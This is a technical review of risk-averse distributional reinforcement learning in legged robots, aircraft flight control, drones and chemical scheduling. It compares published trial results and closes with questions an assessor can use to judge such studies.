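Several trials use the Wang risk measure, which replaces each cumulative probability τ with Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + ξ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A positive ξ gives bad outcomes more weight but still gives good ones some weight. If the return is normally distributed, the measure equals the mean minus ξ standard deviations. For the forklift at full speed, the 5% chance of tipping counts as 13% at ξ = 0.5 and as 44% at ξ = 1.5.

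Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, combined this measure with PPO and a quantile critic. They trained one policy for a range of risk settings, so an operator can change the setting while the robot walks. They commanded ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to walk up steps of 27 cm and 41 cm at 1.2 m/s. A refusal means the robot made no real attempt, and a failure means it tried but did not get up the step.

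| Setting | 27 cm step: refused, failed, succeeded | 41 cm step: refused, failed, succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 2, 4, 2 | 6, 1, 0 |
| Risk-neutral | 1, 6, 1 | 0, 7, 0 |
| Risk-seeking | 0, 3, 5 | 0, 7, 0 |

(These counts follow from the published percentages, which imply eight tries per setting on the lower step and seven on the higher one. The paper's text gives those two numbers the other way round.)

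No setting got the robot up the 41 cm step, so stopping was the right decision, and the difference between one failure and seven is unlikely to be chance. On the 27 cm step, the risk-seeking setting had the most successes and the fewest failures. Risk aversion led the robot to make fewer attempts, but there is no sign that it made them safer. Four of six risk-averse attempts failed, compared with three of eight for the risk-seeking setting.

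A simulated obstacle course showed the same trade-off. The risk-averse robot walked slowly and descended steep stairs safely every time, but it would not climb a 55 cm barrier or step down into an 85 cm pit. The risk-seeking robot attempted every obstacle and usually fell on the stairs. Freezing can also happen without a risk measure. In one baseline, Schneider and colleagues adjusted caution by scaling the reward for following speed commands. At the most cautious setting, this reward was zero and the robot learned to stand still.

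Shi, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning*, trained a Unitree Aliengo robot with PPO and a quantile critic to maximise 50% CVaR, with γ = 0.99 at 50 Hz. They compared it with ordinary PPO, PPO trained on a wider range of conditions, and RMA, a method that infers properties of the surroundings. The simulated load tests used three random seeds with ten repeats each, and measured how much of each episode the robot completed before falling.

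| Simulated test | PPO | Best other baseline | 50% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 4.5 kg arm, flat ground | 19% | 32% | 99% |
| Moving arm, flat ground | 30% | 25% | 52% |
| Moving arm, rough ground | 26% | 28% | 31% |
| Landings from a 40 cm platform | 14% | 44% | 93% |
| Landings from a 45 cm platform | 14% | 21% | 31% |

The first three rows give the share of the episode completed before a fall, in trials without pushes, and the last two give the share of successful landings. The risk-averse robot did best in every row, but its advantage varied greatly. Raising the platform by 5 cm removed most of it. The real robot recovered from pushes and missed steps, but the paper gives no failure counts for hardware.

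The reward in this study also includes rare artificial penalties. For example, if the robot's body rolls by more than 1 radian, it has a one in 10,000 chance of losing 100 at each step. Shi and colleagues argue that such penalties barely change the mean but strongly affect the worst outcomes. However, CVaR at a level of 50% can at most double the weight of any outcome, so this penalty lowers the objective by at most 0.02 per step, compared with 0.01 under the mean. The improvement therefore probably has another cause, such as the extra weight on falls during training.

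### Hardware results from 2025 and 2026

Engineers can also use a learned distribution to choose a robot's training conditions. In *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) trained a separate critic to predict 32 quantiles of discounted safety cost. The cost rises when the robot tilts too far, folds its legs too close to its body or hits something with a thigh or shank. They averaged the two highest quantiles, roughly the worst 6% of outcomes, and made conditions with high averages more common in training. They still trained the policy with ordinary PPO and an unchanged reward.

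The main baseline was a curriculum that favours conditions where the robot's returns are improving. Over six training runs per method, the new curriculum reduced the failure rate on a moderately hard mix of simulated terrain from 6.2% to 4.8%. That difference is only about 1.7 standard errors if the runs are independent. The improvement on an even mix of terrain was 0.16 percentage points.

The hardware results were stronger. On ANYmal-D, shank collisions were 63% less common than with the baseline curriculum, and the rate was lower in each of three matched pairs of training runs. If the choice of curriculum had no effect, the rate would still be lower in all three pairs one time in eight. Ovinnikov and colleagues observed no shank collisions in their trials on a production stair-climbing robot.

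This method maximises a mean over training conditions that include more of the dangerous ones. It therefore resembles CVaR in its pessimistic reading, without requiring the robot to avoid risk while it works. The critic uses 32 quantiles and one-step targets, the combination that missed the slow breakdown hazard in the earlier example. That limitation probably matters less here, because leg collisions soon follow visibly risky states and the critic only has to rank training conditions.

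Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, maximised the mean return of a Unitree Go2 robot subject to a lower limit on the return's CVaR. They report nearly twice the mean and tail performance of PPO in simulated environments with disturbances. In the training comparison, at α = 25% with ten runs per method, a distributional PPO that maximised CVaR directly tended to learn less from successes, because CVaR ignores the best returns. Their method estimates the tail from short stretches of experience and replaces everything after each stretch with a predicted mean, so the constraint covers only what goes wrong within a stretch.

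On the real robot, a selection algorithm tried policies trained at different risk levels and found the best one for unfamiliar terrain within two minutes. It chose by mean undiscounted return, so the selection itself was risk-neutral. It also had to try every policy at least once, including any likely to make the robot fall.

*Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies QR-DQN to spacecraft and penalises the variance of the mission return. This penalty also discourages unusually good missions, so a planner should check whether CVaR, computed from the same quantiles, leads to the same choice.

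### Risk aversion or better learning?

A distributional controller may do better because it learns more reliably or because it avoids risk. Separating these causes requires comparing a standard learner, a risk-neutral distributional learner and a risk-averse distributional learner. *Risk-sensitive Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control* (Seres, Liu and van Kampen, 2023) compares all three in a simulation of a Cessna Citation II. The controller had to follow pitch and roll commands at 100 Hz, with γ = 0.99. The standard learner was soft actor-critic (SAC), and the distributional versions used implicit quantile critics. The risk-averse version used the Wang measure with the equivalent of ξ = 0.5. The study trained ten agents of each kind.

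| Version | Mean return | Standard deviation of return | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAC | −149 | 177 | 12.5 |
| Distributional, risk-neutral | −122 | 32 | 12.4 |
| Distributional, risk-averse | −118 | 31 | 12.0 |

The standard deviation fell by 82% with or without risk aversion, so this improvement came from distributional learning. The differences in mean return were not statistically significant.

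Risk aversion made a visible difference in a near-stall test. After a long climb, the controller received a command to pitch up to 45 degrees, which the aircraft could not do without stalling. The risk-neutral agent deflected the elevator further, causing the aircraft to oscillate and lose altitude. The risk-averse agent held the angle of attack at 10 degrees and kept climbing, although this lowered its reward, which measured only tracking error and had no term for stalling. The result is encouraging, but it covers a single manoeuvre and includes no stall rate.

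Seres and colleagues argue that it makes no difference to safety whether the predicted spread comes from randomness or from lack of experience, because a controller should avoid both. But a learned return distribution is not necessarily wide in unfamiliar states, so the agent could predict a narrow one there and keep flying.

In the drone trial, by contrast, DQN and the risk-neutral quantile network collided about equally often, so the reduction in collisions came from the risk setting. For ANYmal in simulation, risk-neutral distributional PPO had a return of 27.6, compared with 27.9 for ordinary PPO. Distributional SAC, which did well on the aircraft, reached only 21.1. Whether distributional learning helps seems to depend on the task and the underlying algorithm.

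In two well-known applications, Marc Bellemare and colleagues used distributional learning to steer stratospheric balloons in 2020, and Peter Wurman and colleagues used it to build a racing controller for the game Gran Turismo in 2022. Both used quantile critics but chose actions by the mean return, so their success supports distributional learning but is not evidence for risk aversion.

In some trials, the risk-averse controller also had the higher mean return. For the drone with six obstacles, the mean was 33.5 at α = 0.1 and 23.4 at α = 1. ANYmal's return also generally rose with risk aversion. By definition, a perfectly trained risk-neutral controller would have the highest mean return, at least under its training conditions and with the same discounting. Caution must therefore have compensated for some other problem, such as estimation errors, hidden obstacles or a mismatch between training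 and testing. The advantage is still useful, but it may shrink if the team fixes that problem.

Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control*, report a result that is harder to attribute to risk aversion. Their simulated wheeled robot had 1,000 steps to reach as many goals as possible while avoiding obstacles and restricted areas. A learner with 32 quantiles and γ = 0.99 reached 239 goals in 100 test episodes. Adding the mean safety cost to the training loss raised this to 329, and adding its CVaR raised it to 448. But the average cost of safety violations was 0.05 for both the plain and the CVaR versions, so the robot reached more goals without reducing its violations. The CVaR version's "normalized success rate" of 100% appears to mean only that it reached the most goals.

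As published, the added CVaR term depends on costs recorded in past experience, not on the network's current weights, so its gradient is zero and it can't make the learner choose safer actions. The training targets also select actions by mean predicted cost. The identical results for CVaR levels of 0.9 and 0.95 fit this reading. Unless the code differs from the formula, the extra goals may come from variation between training runs.

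For automated driving, Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 method by Danial Kamran and colleagues that combines a risk-averse implicit quantile network with separate safety guarantees at intersections with blocked views. In a system like this, a low collision rate may be due mainly to the layer that enforces the safety guarantees. An assessor should also ask how often that layer intervened, with and without risk aversion.

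### A whole-run objective for chemical scheduling

Production scheduling needs no discount, because the task ends when every order is complete. Mowbray, Zhang and Del Rio Chanona (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Scheduling of Chemical Production Processes*, simulated a plant with four processing units and eight orders. Processing times and due dates could be uncertain, and the controller had to finish early and avoid late deliveries. The method uses a stochastic search to find better policies, simulating each candidate 50 times and scoring it by the average of the worst 20% of returns. Despite the paper's title, it does not learn a return distribution step by step. It optimises static CVaR directly, but one search takes 450,000 simulations.

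The baseline was a conventional optimiser that replanned using expected values. Over six versions of the problem, with 500 test simulations each, the CVaR-trained policies improved the worst-20% average in five cases, and by 2.3% on average. Risk aversion did not account for all of this improvement. Compared with policies from the same search trained for the mean, the CVaR-trained ones had better tail results in four of six cases, by an average of 1.5%. Mean performance was practically the same, so risk aversion gave a small improvement in the tail with almost no loss in the mean.

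Three of the six CVaR-trained policies violated a constraint in about one test run out of 500, compared with one of the six mean-trained policies and none of the optimiser's schedules. These failures probably never occurred during the search, because an event with a one in 500 chance is absent from 50 simulations 90% of the time. Model error made violations more common. When the assumed limits on processing times were off by 1, the estimated lower bound on one mean-trained policy's chance of meeting the constraint fell from 99% to 95%. Bloor and colleagues warn that meeting constraints only on average is typically not enough for engineering systems.

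### The discount factors in seconds

The trials that state a discount factor all use 0.99, but their control rates differ, so their time constants range from 1 to 10 seconds.

| Trial | Control rate | Time constant | Weight of a harm after 5 s | Hazards beyond the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seres and colleagues, aircraft | 100 Hz | 1 s | 0.7% | Gradual loss of airspeed or altitude |
| Shi and colleagues, walking robot | 50 Hz | 2 s | 8% | Overheating motors, routes with no safe exit |
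| Ovinnikov and colleagues, safety cost of a walking robot | 50 Hz | 2 s | 8% | Damage from repeated impacts |
| Liu and colleagues, drone | 10 Hz | 10 s | 61% | Long dead ends, a draining battery |
| Enwerem and colleagues, wheeled robot | Not stated | 100 steps | Unknown | Most of a 1,000-step episode |
| Mowbray and colleagues, chemical plant | Once per scheduling period | No discount | 100% | Anything after the last order |

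Two seconds is probably long enough for trips and pushes, since a robot falls quickly. One second is very short for an aircraft. At the start of a climb, a stall 10 seconds away has a discount weight of 0.00004. The risk-averse agent in the near-stall test was therefore responding to conditions already close to a stall, and could hardly have planned to avoid them.

The aircraft, drone, Aliengo and wheeled-robot studies all compared different attitudes to risk, but each used a single γ, so they can't show whether a longer horizon would have prevented more failures than a stricter risk level. Seres and colleagues took their γ from an earlier study that had tuned it for standard SAC.

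The controllers for the drone, the two 2023 walking robots and the aircraft applied the risk measure separately at every step, so the drone's α = 0.1 does not refer to the worst tenth of whole flights. Mowbray and colleagues optimised the risk of the whole run, while Zeng and Dixit did so only approximately.

"Risk-averse" also covers a wide range of levels of caution. For normally distributed returns, the aircraft's setting is about as cautious as 70% CVaR, and ANYmal's most cautious setting is close to 17% CVaR. Aliengo used 50% CVaR, and the drone's strictest setting was 10%. None of these settings focuses on outcomes as rare as one in 1,000.

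### Questions for an assessor

1. How many seconds does γ correspond to, and can the harm arrive later than that? If a paper gives γ without the control rate, there is no way to tell.
2. How did a risk-neutral version of the same learner perform? Comparing a risk-averse distributional controller only with a standard one confuses caution with better learning.
3. How did the trial count refusals, timeouts and runs that an operator stopped? On the 41 cm step, the risk-averse robot failed in only one of seven tries, but it never succeeded.
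4. How many times did the team train each controller? Thousands of test runs of one trained network say little about the next network from the same code. The simulated comparison of ANYmal's risk settings used a single training run per method.
5. Were there enough test runs to detect the claimed improvement? To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 10% to 5%, a trial needs about 430 runs per controller. For a fall from 2% to 1%, it needs about 2,300.
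6. Did the team choose the risk level before the final tests? The best of five settings will look better than it is, so the chosen one needs fresh runs.
7. Which direction of the risk parameter means caution? Schneider and colleagues define positive values of the Wang parameter as risk-averse, but their hardware table labels −1.5 that way. A quick check is to give the code a certain return and a gamble with the same mean, and see which it prefers.
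8. Are the reported failures physical events? A better return or a lower average cost is compatible with just as many collisions.
9. What else was keeping the machine safe? External position tracking, a safety layer or an operator with a stop button may not be available in normal use.
10. Where did the controller stop working? The U-shaped obstacle and the 45 cm platform tell a buyer more about safe operating limits than another success under easy conditions would.
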